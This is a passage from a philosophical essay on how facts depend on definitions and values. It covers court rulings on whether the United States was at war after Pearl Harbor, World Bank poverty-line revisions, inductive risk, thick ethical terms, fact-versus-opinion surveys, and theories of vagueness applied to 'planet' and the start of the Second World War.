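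In *West v. Palmetto State Life Insurance* (1943), the Supreme Court of South Carolina ruled against the insurer. The judges reasoned that under the Constitution only Congress could put the country into a state of war, and that the parties had made their contract subject to that law, so the United States was not at war when West died. They compared the attack on Pearl Harbor with Japan's bombing several years earlier of the *Panay*, an American gunboat on the Yangtze, which had not started a war. They thought the two incidents differed "only in magnitude and location", apart from how soon a declaration followed.

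In *New York Life Ins. Co. v. Bennion* (1946), the Tenth Circuit ruled for the insurer, two to one. Judge Murrah wrote for the majority that no one denied the attack had started an armed conflict between two nations. The dispute was over whether this was a war before Congress said so. Murrah held that it was, because Japan had attacked intending to wage war and the United States had resisted with all the force it had. Even if Congress had been unable to meet for thirty days, he argued, a sailor killed in a Pacific sea battle on 7 January 1942 would still have died in a war. He also quoted a Supreme Court decision on Lincoln's 1861 blockade of the South. The Court had held that the President had to meet the Civil War "without waiting for Congress to baptize it with a name".

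But Murrah did not think this settled the case. If the parties had used "war" to mean a declared war, the existence of an undeclared one would not matter. Murrah therefore also asked what the word meant in Bennion's policy. Since the policy was about the risk of death and did not mention any particular kind of war, the majority concluded that "war" meant a "shooting war".

The two decisions differ partly because the policies were worded differently. Courts had already held that a person can die in a war that their own country has not joined. A New York court held this in the case of a passenger on the *Lusitania*, the British liner that a German submarine sank during the First World War, and a Massachusetts court did so in the case of a sailor on the American destroyer *Reuben James*, which the Germans torpedoed in October 1941. The South Carolina judges discussed both cases and saw no conflict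 with their ruling, because those policies excluded death resulting from war, whereas West's depended on whether he was serving in time of war. The same judge could therefore rule against Bennion's beneficiary and for West's, if "in time of war" refers to the legal condition of the country.

The wording doesn't explain everything, though. The Tenth Circuit also held that a state of war had existed since the attack, but the South Carolina judges denied this. Courts had also ruled for the beneficiaries of other men killed at Pearl Harbor, in *Savage v. Sun Life Assur. Co. of Canada* (1944), *Rosenau v. Idaho Mutual Benefit Ass'n* and *Pang v. Sun Life Assurance Co. of Canada*, and the Tenth Circuit described the exclusions in those cases as identical or similar to Bennion's.

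In *Pang*, the Supreme Court of Hawaii relied on the wording of the declaration. Roosevelt had asked Congress to declare that a state of war had existed since 7 December, but the resolution named no starting date. In 1898, Congress had declared on 25 April that the country had been at war with Spain since 21 April. The judges inferred that Congress could have dated the war with Japan from the attack but had not. Japan's Imperial Headquarters, however, had announced during the attack that the war had begun at dawn. When Congress later defined the period of the war for veterans' benefits, it chose 7 December as the start.

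Judge Huxman, dissenting in *Bennion*, argued that if Pearl Harbor was a war from the first bomb, so was the *Panay* incident. He also pointed to the clashes between Soviet and Japanese forces in Manchuria, some of which lasted for days, while both governments maintained diplomatic relations and considered themselves at peace. Murrah's test can distinguish at least the *Panay* incident from Pearl Harbor, because the United States did not respond to the *Panay* attack by fighting back with everything it had. The test also does not rely on hindsight, since Japan's intention and the American resistance were both facts on the morning of 7 December.

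Huxman had a better argument, which was that the word "war" was ambiguous and courts read an ambiguous policy in favour of the insured person, because the company chose the words. The majority accepted this rule but found nothing ambiguous in "war", which is hard to believe when judges in several states had already read the word in both ways. Huxman's approach would have decided the case without saying which meaning was correct. It makes the company pay for leaving the word undefined, and a company can easily avoid this by defining the word in its next policy. The insurer in *Pang v. Sun Life Assurance Co. of Canada* did so shortly after the attack, by adding "whether declared or not" after "war".

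## Value judgements inside factual statements

Whoever defines "poor" has to decide what nobody should have to live without, whereas an insurer can define "war" without deciding whether any war is good or bad. "About 838 million people lived in extreme poverty in 2022" is a count based on household surveys, but economists with another view of what people need would have counted a different number.

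Values can affect research when people decide what to study, which definition or threshold to use, and how much evidence is enough.

Choosing what to study does not make the answer less objective. An organisation may count the poor because it cares about them, but its motive has no effect on how many people live on less than a given sum. A bad selection of true answers can still mislead. A newspaper that reported every crime by immigrants and no crimes by anyone else could mislead its readers without printing a false sentence.

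A choice of definition bears on objectivity because it changes the conditions under which the statement is true. Definitions of "planet" also reflect people's purposes, but an astronomer can choose one without a view about how anybody should live. A decision about evidence affects whether people accept a statement, but not whether it is true.

### Counting the extremely poor

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than a fixed amount a day. In June 2025 it raised this amount from $2.15 to $3.00, and its estimate of how many people were extremely poor in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, according to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025). The amounts are in international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. One international dollar buys about what a US dollar bought in the United States in 2017 for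 the old line and in 2021 for the new one.

The Bank set the new line in four steps:

1. It took the national poverty lines of 23 countries that had low-income status when they last set one.
2. It converted these lines into 2021 international dollars.
3. It found the median, which was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04.
4. It rounded this to the nearest ten cents.

Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the national poverty lines contain judgements about what people need. Low-income countries typically add the cost of a basket of food to an allowance for other needs, and someone must decide what each includes. The World Bank also decided to apply the standard of the poorest countries to the whole world. The United Kingdom's line is about $30 a day, and 80% of the world's population would count as poor by that standard, according to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025).

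Even rounding $3.04 down to $3.00 left out something like 18 million people. That estimate comes from the Bank's data for 2024, in which 545 million people lived on less than $2.40 a day and 817 million on less than $3.00, an average of about 4.5 million people for every cent in between.

The new data and the new poverty line had opposite effects on the count of poor people. Our World in Data separated these effects for 2024 by calculating how many people would have counted as poor if the line had risen only with American inflation, which was 11% between 2017 and 2021.

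| Income and price data | Poverty line | People below the line in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | $2.15 in 2017 prices | 692 million |
| New | $2.38 in 2021 prices, which buys the same | about 540 million |
| New | $3.00 in 2021 prices | 817 million |

The new data lowered the count by about 152 million, mainly because a new Indian survey recorded more consumption and new price data showed lower living costs in poor countries. The higher line then added about 277 million, for a net rise of 125 million, the same as the Bank's figure for 2022.

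This split depends on what counts as keeping the line the same. The Bank calculates that the new price data alone would have raised the line to about $2.50. Interpolating between the figures above puts very roughly 590 million people below $2.50. On that estimate, the new data lowered the count by about 100 million and the higher line raised it by about 230 million. On either calculation, the count would have fallen without the higher line.

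World Bank economists summed up the revision by writing that "the world is poorer than we thought". Our World in Data used the same figures and reported that the world's poorest have higher incomes than earlier estimates showed. Someone at the tenth percentile of global income can buy 16% more than the old data implied. The two summaries are compatible because the economists were counting people below a poverty line that had moved, while Our World in Data was comparing incomes.

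The economists also deny that the new line reflects "rising ambitions of what it means to be non-poor". Several countries, mostly in West Africa, had improved their surveys and found consumption they had previously missed, such as food eaten outside the home. They raised their poverty lines to match, in Mali's case from $1.95 to $3.41. This makes sense within Mali, since otherwise a better questionnaire would have seemed to lift people out of poverty. But the Bank applies the new line everywhere, including in countries that still use less thorough surveys. A household there whose measured consumption is $2.70 a day was above the old line, even after adjusting for inflation, but is below the new one, although neither its living conditions nor the survey has changed. The Bank accepts that its higher lines for middle-income countries partly reflect rising standards.

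A change described as "new data" can also include a change of definition. India's older surveys asked households what they had spent on everything over the previous 30 days. The new survey asks about the last seven days for foods such as milk and eggs, and the last 365 for rare purchases such as clothing. Data For India's *Changes in the World Bank's measurement of poverty in India* explains that people recall more spending this way and so appear richer. The World Bank also changed what it counts as consumption in India. It now includes free food from the government, valued at market prices, and leaves out rent, jewellery, durable goods and hospital bills. As a result, its estimate of extreme poverty in India in 2011–12 fell from 22.9% to 16.2% at the same $2.15 poverty line. Data For India attributes the fall to the recall periods alone, but the 16.2% figure reflects both changes.

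How far back to ask people to remember is mostly a question of accuracy, which researchers can test by trying different periods on similar households. Whether to count hospital bills depends partly on what makes a life better. The World Bank reasons that a medical emergency uses up money without improving a household's welfare. In *What Lies Behind the World Bank’s Estimates of Low Poverty and Inequality* (The India Forum, 2025), the economist Himanshu calls this absurd because treatment improves people's health. He and the Bank could agree on exactly what a family spent and still disagree about whether to count its hospital bills.

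The count can also change when the poverty line stays the same. A later World Bank update raised the 2024 figure by about 22 million, to 839 million, mostly because the estimated poverty rate in Sub-Saharan Africa went up. The update included new survey data from Nigeria and a new method for countries without surveys.

### Mixed claims

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova would call the Bank's headline figure a mixed claim. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), she defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. For example, "unemployment lowers well-being" is empirical because it could turn out to be false, but testing it requires first deciding whether doing well means feeling cheerful, being satisfied with one's life, or having good health and friends.

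One response is that the values are easy to remove. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel distinguished characterising something by a standard from appraising it. A physiologist can call an animal anaemic because it has fewer red blood cells than some standard, without saying that anaemia is bad. Similarly, an economist can report that 838 million people lived on less than $3.00 a day and leave others to decide whether that is poverty. This amounts to writing a definition into the statement, and it does produce a claim that people can check without agreeing about values.

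But governments and charities want to know about poverty, and they care about the $3.00 figure only because they think it measures poverty. Counts at $1 and at $30 would be just as accurate. The value judgement is still there, in the decision to treat one of these counts as the number of extremely poor people. Alexandrova therefore accepts that the science of well-being will contain mixed claims, and looks for ways to make them trustworthy. Scientists might fail to notice the values in their measures, or might impose values that the people they study would reject. She makes three proposals:

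- Scientists should bring into the open the value judgements that their measures presuppose.
- They should check whether a finding survives disagreement about those judgements.
- If it doesn't, they should consult the people whom the research affects.

The Bank is fairly open about the line, since it explains how it set it and lets users of its database choose their own. But readers of a headline about 838 million people rarely see the explanation.

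The check for disagreement is useful because it gives mixed results. According to the Bank, 1.3 billion people escaped extreme poverty between 1990 and 2022 by the old figures and 1.5 billion by the new ones, so the claim that extreme poverty fell by more than a billion holds under both sets of figures. So does the claim that Sub-Saharan Africa has more extremely poor people than any other region. The update raised the region's count from 448 million to 559 million and lowered South Asia's from 186 million to 142 million (World Bank 2025).

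Whether other claims are true depends on the poverty line used. The Bank's standard for upper-middle-income countries is $8.30 a day, and about 3.8 billion people lived on less than that in 2022, slightly more than the 3.7 billion in 1990. Someone who thinks $8.30 is the right standard would have to deny that the number of poor people has fallen. But the world's population grew from about 5.3 billion to 8 billion over that period, so the *share* of people below $8.30 fell from about 70% to just under half. "A smaller share of people are poor than in 1990" is true by all these standards, and an economist can assert it without choosing between them.

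Consultation is harder to arrange for a global poverty line, since governments set the national lines behind it, and the people who live near those lines may have had no say. *Democratising Measurement* (2022) describes a smaller attempt, in which Alexandrova and Mark Fabian worked with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to develop a concept of thriving with the people its use would affect. Consultation makes experts less likely to impose their own values, but someone still has to decide whom to consult, and people used to hardship may ask for too little. Calling a measure "objective" because everyone concerned helped to design it also gives the word a different meaning from the one used so far. Such a measure would be fairer and more open, but a claim that used it would still depend on their judgement of what matters. The check for disagreement, by contrast, can show that a particular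 conclusion does not depend on the disputed judgement.

### How much evidence is enough

Even when people agree on a definition, they have to decide when the evidence is good enough to say that something meets it. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot make this decision without ethics. His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
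2. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner argues that scientists should want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. They can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

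A little decision theory makes the fourth premise precise. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *a* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *r* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − *p*)*a*, and the expected cost of rejecting is *pr*. Accepting is therefore better when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *r*).

If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a scientist should accept it once it is more likely than not. If wrongly accepting it is 99 times as bad, the scientist should wait until its probability is above 0.99. Evidence determines that probability, but experiments on the drug can't measure how bad a death is compared with a delay in treatment.

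In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let other people decide what to do. A scientist who accepts that a batch of vaccine contains no live polio virus cannot serve both a physician deciding whether to inoculate a child and a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey, because they need different amounts of evidence. If the scientist instead reports a probability of 0.97, both can use it.

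Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.97 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it, and this seems right. A woman can be fairly confident that it will rain without accepting any claim about how confident she ought to be.

Heather Douglas gave a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). "Inductive risk" is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis, and Douglas argues that scientists face it long before they calculate a final probability. In one of her examples, rats were fed dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and reported different numbers of tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as cancerous makes dioxin look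 more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation if the judgement is wrong, while counting them as harmless risks leaving the public exposed. Any probability a statistician then calculates depends on the pathologist's decision.

Douglas's argument also depends on the premise that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes. Someone who rejects this premise could say that a pathologist should just report what is most likely and leave the consequences to regulators. But that is also a policy about errors, because it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

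Jeffrey's supporters can assign probabilities at an earlier stage, by asking the pathologist to call a slide 60% likely to be cancerous. This would help, but scientists also choose a breed of rat, a range of doses and a statistical model, and they can't attach a probability to every choice. Gregor Betz suggests in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists can instead hedge their statements until nobody could reasonably doubt them, for instance by reporting a wide range of possible effects. They would still be using a threshold of evidence, but one so high that people with very different values would all accept it. However, a regulator may learn very little from such a cautious statement.

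Rudner and Douglas have a strong case that values affect which claims scientists accept, but whether a liver has a tumour doesn't depend on the pathologist's values. Douglas gives values an indirect role, in which they help a scientist decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. She rules out a direct role, in which they would act as reasons for the conclusion itself, as when a scientist decides that dioxin is harmless because regulation would be expensive.

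Scientists often set the threshold by convention instead of working it out for each case. Oktar and colleagues give the example of researchers who agree to declare a null hypothesis false if *p* < 0.05, which means that data at least as extreme as those observed would turn up less than one time in twenty if the hypothesis were true. Particle physicists usually require about one in 3.5 million before they announce a discovery, so a result that psychologists would publish as a finding might be only a hint in particle physics. The truth of "Physicists have discovered a new particle" therefore depends partly on a shared norm, even though the particle's existence does not.

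### Words that describe and evaluate at once

A word like "cruel" seems to contain a value judgement. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called ethical concepts of this kind, such as courage, treachery and brutality, "thick". They describe an action and also express an attitude to it. Thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate an action but give hardly any information about it. Someone told that a neighbour did something wrong does not know whether it was a murder or a broken promise.

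Hilary Putnam centred his argument in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) on the word "cruel". Someone who calls a child's teacher very cruel has criticised the teacher and need not add that the teacher is bad. A historian can also write that a king was exceptionally cruel, or that a regime's cruelties provoked several rebellions, and other historians can check these claims against the records. Putnam concluded that facts and values are "entangled" in such words. He rejected the claim that every judgement belongs to one side or the other, with facts open to reason and values a matter of taste, but he did not deny that facts and values differ.

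Putnam also argued that science relies on values such as simplicity and coherence. Physicists preferred Einstein's theory of gravitation to a rival by Alfred North Whitehead decades before anyone thought of an observation that would decide between them. This example is weaker support than "cruel" for the claim that factual statements contain value judgements. Physicists accepted Einstein's theory partly because it was simple, but the theory describes space, time and matter, and their preference for simplicity does not turn that description into an evaluation.

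The usual reply, associated with R. M. Hare, is that calling an act "cruel" describes it as causing deep suffering and, separately, condemns it. If so, a speaker could give the description without the condemnation. Putnam answered with two counterexamples. Surgery before anaesthetics caused terrible pain, but the surgeons were not usually cruel. A person can also be very cruel without causing any obvious pain, for example by leading a talented young person into a dissolute life to stop that talent from developing.

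These examples show that "causing deep suffering" does not define cruelty, but a longer description might do better. A cruel act could be described as one that seriously harms someone and is done by a person who wants the harm or is indifferent to it. This excludes the conscientious surgeon and includes the corrupter of talent. John McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) argues more generally that some value terms may have no such description. The acts that people call cruel might have nothing in common that a person could notice without understanding the point of condemning cruelty. An outsider who lacked that understanding would then not know how to classify a new act, even with a long list of past examples.

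Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka show in *From Thick to Thin* (2009) how one could accept much of this and still separate description from evaluation. On one of the patterns they propose, a thick term means roughly that an act is bad because it has some features of a certain general type, without specifying which ones. The analysis uses only a thin term, "bad", and a description. But one would still have to judge what is bad to find out which acts the word applies to. So even if a word's meaning can be separated into description and evaluation, people may not be able to apply the word without evaluating anything.

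Suppose two people know exactly how hard a teacher in 1950 caned a boy, how much it hurt and why the teacher did it. One thinks the punishment was for the boy's good, and the other thinks no child's good requires it. They may disagree about whether it was cruel, and no further record from the school would settle the question. They would still agree that it is cruel to torture a cat for fun. Similarly, historians can check most claims about cruel kings because nearly everyone condemns the acts involved.

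In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Pekka Väyrynen argues that the evaluation a thick word conveys is usually not part of its meaning. Someone who sees nothing wrong with open displays of sexuality will avoid calling a show lewd, but will also be reluctant to say that it is *not* lewd, because both statements suggest that lewdness would be a fault. Ordinary parts of a word's meaning don't carry over into denials this way. For example, a man who denies that his brother is a bachelor does not suggest that the brother is unmarried. If Väyrynen is right, the strict meaning of "lewd" could be purely descriptive, although people who reject the attitude behind the word would still be right to avoid it.

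Putnam's examples show that sorting sentences by their vocabulary will not separate facts from values, because a historian and an angry parent can use the same word for different purposes. But the examples don't rule out that the two people arguing about the cane can separate what they agree on from what they dispute.

### How people sort statements

*Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018) reports a Pew Research Center survey that tested how well 5,035 American adults could tell factual statements from opinions. They classified five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline statements. Pew told them that a factual statement is one that objective evidence could prove or disprove, whether or not it is accurate. An opinion reflects the values and beliefs of whoever expresses it, and evidence cannot definitively settle it.

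Only 26% of respondents classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% classified all five opinions correctly. Someone guessing at random would get all five right in either set about 3% of the time. However, 72% got at least three of the factual statements right, and 78% got at least three of the opinions right. Someone guessing would get at least three right half the time.

Pew's results mix several kinds of error. One of the factual statements was that Barack Obama was born in the United States. This is clearly factual by Pew's definition, and would be even if it were false. Yet only 89% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans classified it as factual. Partisanship explains the gap between the parties, but the Democrats who got it wrong had no obvious partisan motive. Some of the people who got it wrong may also have taken "factual" to mean "true".

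Other statements may be hard to classify because of their wording. Pew classified as an opinion the statement that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour "is essential for the health of the U.S. economy". This is close to a mixed claim, because economists can study how a higher minimum wage would affect employment and prices. But they need a view about which effects matter most before they can call the economy healthy. A respondent who called the statement factual may have been thinking of the effects on employment. Partisanship also mattered, since Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to call it factual. Pew seems to have recognised the general problem, because it left its two borderline statements out of the scores, including the statement that voter fraud has undermined the results of American elections.

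Matthew Mettler and Jeffery Mondak tried to separate confusion from partisanship in *Fact-opinion differentiation* (2024). They asked 2,500 Americans to classify twelve statements as fact or opinion. Someone who is confused or guessing should make mistakes in both directions, while a partisan should tend to call statements facts when they favour their own side and opinions when they favour the other. Both kinds of mistake were more common than correct answers, and about 46% of respondents did no better than chance. Accuracy rose with political knowledge and education. People who felt much more warmly towards their own party than the other made more of the partisan mistakes.

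This is better evidence than Pew's about why people make mistakes, but it cannot show whether the statements are unclear. Mettler and Mondak had to decide in advance which answers were correct, so a thoughtful respondent who saw an empirical claim in a statement they had labelled an opinion would be marked wrong.

People may also be answering different questions. Oktar and colleagues distinguish between deciding whether a statement *can* be true, whether it *is* true, and whether to assert it as true. Pew asked about the first, but someone who refuses to call an unwelcome statement factual may be answering the second or third. The researchers add that people may think a statement can't be true or false either because it seems subjective, as with tastes in food, or because nobody could find out, as with some questions about God. Only the first reason suggests that the statement isn't about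 an objective fact. Their review proposes a framework for future research and contains no new measurements, so it doesn't show how common these confusions are.

*What do people want to fact-check?* (Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem with the word "unverifiable". The study analysed 2,473 statements that 457 people submitted to an AI fact-checking system because they were unsure about them. A language model labelled 21.4% of these statements unverifiable, which the abstract rounds up to "roughly one in four", compared with only 3.1% of a sample from FEVER, a standard collection of claims for testing fact-checking systems.

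Most of the 21.4% of statements that the model judged unverifiable are not value judgements. The model labelled only 4.5% of all statements normative, meaning that they expressed a value judgement or a view about what people should do, and it judged 63% of those unverifiable, so they make up only about 13% of the unverifiable statements. Many of the rest must be predictions and speculation, because the model's instructions gave "JD Vance will run for President in 2028" as an example of an unverifiable claim. That claim does not depend on anyone's values, and although nobody can verify it yet, anyone will be able to in 2028.

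The 4.5% figure probably undercounts statements that involve values. The model was instructed to label a statement descriptive if its moral tone was only implied, so a claim about how many people live in poverty would not count as normative. The labels are also uncertain, since no human checked them and the instructions gave the same two examples for directly and indirectly verifiable claims. The comparison with FEVER is more reliable than either percentage, because the same model labelled both sets. It suggests that people bring fact-checkers many more questions that evidence can't yet settle than FEVER contains. It doesn't measure confusion or partisanship, and it can't distinguish an unclear statement from a clear one about the future.

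## Whether the boundary is fuzzy

Someone can argue that no sharp line separates fact from norm without examining Pluto, the war or any other case, because the argument starts from how language works:

1. Every statement uses words, and shared norms govern how people apply words.
2. If the truth of a statement depends on a shared norm, the statement is not wholly objective.
3. Some statements depend on shared norms more than others do.
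4. So there is no sharp boundary between objective statements and statements that rest on shared norms.

### What the premises establish

The premise about words is hard to deny, and it holds even in arithmetic. The linguist Keith Allan (2023), in *Why truth is necessarily pragmatic*, points out that "1 + 1 = 2" is true in ordinary notation, but in binary the correct sum is "1 + 1 = 10". The philosopher Peter Ludlow (2014), in *Living Words*, makes the stronger claim that no word has completely settled rules. Ludlow can't say how many books he has written until somebody decides whether edited volumes, a fifty-page e-book and unpublished drafts count, and the answer could be anything from two to ten. He thinks that even "hexagonal" and "straight line" have some unsettled cases. The argument doesn't depend on Ludlow's claim, because a rule can be exact and still be a shared norm, as the rule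 for "prime number" is.

The argument looks convincing only because "depends" changes its meaning halfway through. All sentences depend on norms for their meaning, but as the example of the kilometre showed, that doesn't make Pluto's radius any less objective, so premise 2 is false on this reading. If "depends" instead means that people's acceptance helps create the fact, premise 2 is true of banknotes and declarations of war. But then it doesn't apply to every statement, and it no longer matters that every statement uses words. This objection doesn't require dividing a statement's truth between language and the world, so Quine's doubts about that division don't affect it.

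Even if "depends" had one meaning throughout, the conclusion would not follow. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that no statement is wholly objective, and a boundary with nothing on one side isn't fuzzy. Dependence comes in degrees, but that doesn't make the boundary fuzzy either. Bank balances, for example, come in degrees, but there is an exact line between overdrawn accounts and the rest.

A better version of the argument starts from words whose rules leave something open. Before 2006 the rules for "planet" allowed several definitions, so the truth of "Pluto is a planet" depended on which one a speaker adopted, though Pluto's radius did not. Even if Ludlow is right that every word has unsettled cases, most statements are about settled ones. It is unclear whether his short e-book is a book, but *Moby-Dick* certainly is. The remaining question is one of vagueness, namely whether a sharp line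 separates the settled cases from the unsettled ones.

### The last day of childhood

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, which no amount of investigation seems able to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates the problem with a sorites argument, a name that comes from the Greek word for a heap:

- A one-day-old human being is a child.
- If a human being is a child at the age of *n* days, that human being is still a child at *n* + 1 days.
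- So a 36,500-day-old human being is a child.

The conclusion that a person 36,500 days old is a child is false, since that is almost a hundred years. A one-day-old is certainly a child, so the mistake must be the claim that one more day never makes a difference. But denying that claim seems to imply that childhood has a last day. A legislature can set such a day for a particular purpose, but neither biology nor the ordinary use of "child" seems to determine one.

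The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that there is a last day of childhood but that nobody can know which day it is. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, describes the corresponding view of "tall" as positing a "sharp but unknowable boundary" between people who are tall and people who are not. On Williamson's theory, the way people use "child" determines the boundary, but too intricately for anyone to work out where it lies. This keeps the logic simple but implies a fact that no one could ever discover. If Williamson is right, there may also be an exact line between statements that depend on a choice of definition and statements that don't, and calling that line fuzzy only expresses our ignorance. There would also have been a correct answer in 2005 to whether Pluto was a planet, but people could not have found it by observing Pluto or consulting a dictionary.

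People can be too quick to call a question unanswerable. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the question of where a snake's tail begins, which an anatomist can answer by following the ribs. However, nobody has proposed a similar way to find the boundaries of childhood.

Other philosophers say that truth comes in degrees. "She is a child" is completely true of a newborn, with a value of 1, and becomes slightly less true each day until its value reaches 0. This fits the idea that statements rest on norms to different degrees, and it makes the second step of the sorites very nearly true. In Allan's example, a tomato belongs to the vegetables to degree 0.68 and to the fruits to degree 0.14. But Allan calculated these figures from a 1969 study in which people listed as many vegetables and fruits as they could. The figures therefore measure how readily people think of tomatoes, not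 how true it is to classify the tomato as a fruit, as a botanist does.

Degrees of truth also create a logical problem. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. Suppose that "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each true to degree 0.5. On the usual rule, two statements joined by "and" are together as true as the less true of them, so "the blob is pink and red" is also half true. But it should be false, since nothing is both pink and red all over. "The blob is pink and pink" should be exactly as true as "the blob is pink". Both statements combine 0.5 with 0.5 but need different results, so no rule based only on degrees can get both right. A supporter of degrees could accept that the blob is half-truly pink and red, but the same rules also make "the blob is red and it is not red" half true.

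Fine's own theory, which philosophers call supervaluation, avoids this by looking at the ways in which people could make a vague word precise. In one of Fine's examples, someone defines "nice" for whole numbers by saying that a number above 15 is nice and a number below 13 is not. The definition leaves out 13, 14 and 15. Anyone can complete it, and a completion is admissible if it respects the two rules already laid down. "20 is nice" is true on every admissible completion, so Fine counts it as true. "14 is nice" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. In general:

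- A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every admissible definition of its words.
- It is definitely false if it is false on every admissible definition.
- Otherwise it is neither.

"The blob is pink and red" is false on every admissible definition, because any way of drawing the line between pink and red puts the blob on one side. Likewise, every precise definition of "child" gives childhood a last day, so the theory counts it as true that there is a last day, and the second step of the sorites as false. But different definitions give different days, so it is not true of any particular day that childhood ends then. Many people find this hard to accept, and Fine granted that some consequences of the theory are counter-intuitive. Fine later gave up the theory and now holds that vagueness belongs only to a range of cases, never to a single case by itself. But checking a claim against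 every definition is still useful when the rival definitions are few and written down.

### Planets and dates on every definition

Astronomers and historians have done this for "planet" and for the start of the war. The table applies Fine's test to the five definitions of "planet" compared earlier and to the eight proposed starting dates, which run from 1914 to December 1941.

| Statement | True on | False on | Result |
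|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter is a planet | All five definitions | None | Definitely true |
| Pluto is a planet | The IAU's draft, the geophysical definition, the historical nine | The IAU's 2006 definition, Margot and colleagues' simpler proposal | Neither |
| Ceres is a planet | The IAU's draft, the geophysical definition | The other three | Neither |
| If Ceres is a planet, so is Pluto | All five definitions | None | Definitely true |
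| Halley's Comet is a planet | None | All five definitions | Definitely false |
| The war had begun by 1942 | All eight dates | None | Definitely true |
| The war had begun by January 1938 | 1914, 1931, 1937 | The five later dates | Neither |
| The war had begun by 1900 | None | All eight dates | Definitely false |

People who disagree about the definition of "planet" can still agree that Jupiter is one. They can also agree on how the unsettled cases relate to each other. No definition in the list counts Ceres as a planet but not Pluto, so "if Ceres is a planet, so is Pluto" is definitely true, even though neither "Ceres is a planet" nor "Pluto is a planet" is definitely true.

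"Pluto is a planet" is true on three of the five definitions, but that doesn't make it 60% true, because the fraction depends on how many definitions people happen to have proposed. Publishing a sixth definition that excluded Pluto would lower the fraction to 50%, although Pluto would be the same and people might still use the word "planet" as before.

None of the five definitions is completely precise. Ludlow thinks the 2006 definition narrowed the meaning of "planet" by excluding Pluto but did not sharpen it, because astronomers did not say how clean an orbit has to be. Fine's theory allows an imprecise definition to settle some cases, and requires every more precise version to settle those cases the same way. So putting a number on "cleared" wouldn't change the verdict on Jupiter, but it might matter for a young planet of another star that is still clearing its orbit.

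The test also misses one way in which a statement can depend on norms. "Britain had declared war on Germany by the end of 1939" is definitely true, because it is true on any reasonable definition of its words. But the declaration is an institutional fact. We can use the test to check whether a statement's truth depends on which definition we choose, but not whether acceptance helped create the fact or whether the definition contains a value judgement, as in a mixed claim.

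### Which definitions are admissible

An admissible definition respects how competent speakers already use the word, but people can disagree about whether a definition does. Fine's formal theory uses the notion of admissibility without defining it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judge ways of making a term precise by how simple they are, how much existing usage they conserve and how fruitful they are. These criteria are norms, so the test for whether a statement depends on a norm itself relies on norms.

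The word "planet" originally meant a wanderer, and Ludlow notes that the original planets included the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. If that ancient definition were admissible, "the Earth is a planet" would no longer be definitely true. We exclude that definition because no one uses the word that way now. A similar doubt affects the list of start dates for the Second World War. A few historians treat both world wars as one long crisis beginning in 1914, and it is unclear whether they are still using the name "Second World War" in an acceptable way.

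Fine anticipated the problem. If Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man and James has slightly fewer hairs than Herbert, James may be a borderline case of a borderline case. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some think it is an illusion, partly because speakers rarely talk about borderline borderline cases. Others reply that speakers rarely say "a million million" either, though the phrase makes sense.

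"The Moon is not a planet" may be a case of this kind. It is true on every definition in the list except the geophysical one. Some planetary scientists use that definition in published research, but most English speakers would think it a mistake to call the Moon a planet. If the geophysical definition is admissible, the statement's truth depends on which definition one chooses. If it isn't, the statement is as secure as "Jupiter is a planet". No fact about English usage seems to settle whether the definition is admissible, so somebody who knew all the physical facts and all the community's rules still could not say whether the statement depends on a choice of definition.

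This version of the argument is the best support for calling the boundary fuzzy, in the sense that some statements are borderline. The original argument, at its strongest, supports only the claim that every statement is mixed, in the weak sense that its truth depends on both language and the world. Neither version supports the claim that people disagree about where the boundary is, because none of the premises is about what people think.

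The vagueness of "admissible" matters only for statements on which a doubtful definition disagrees with the others. Jupiter is a planet on all five definitions, on the ancient one, and on one that counts only the four giants, so deciding which of these are admissible would not change whether Jupiter counts as a planet.

### Taking the disputed word away

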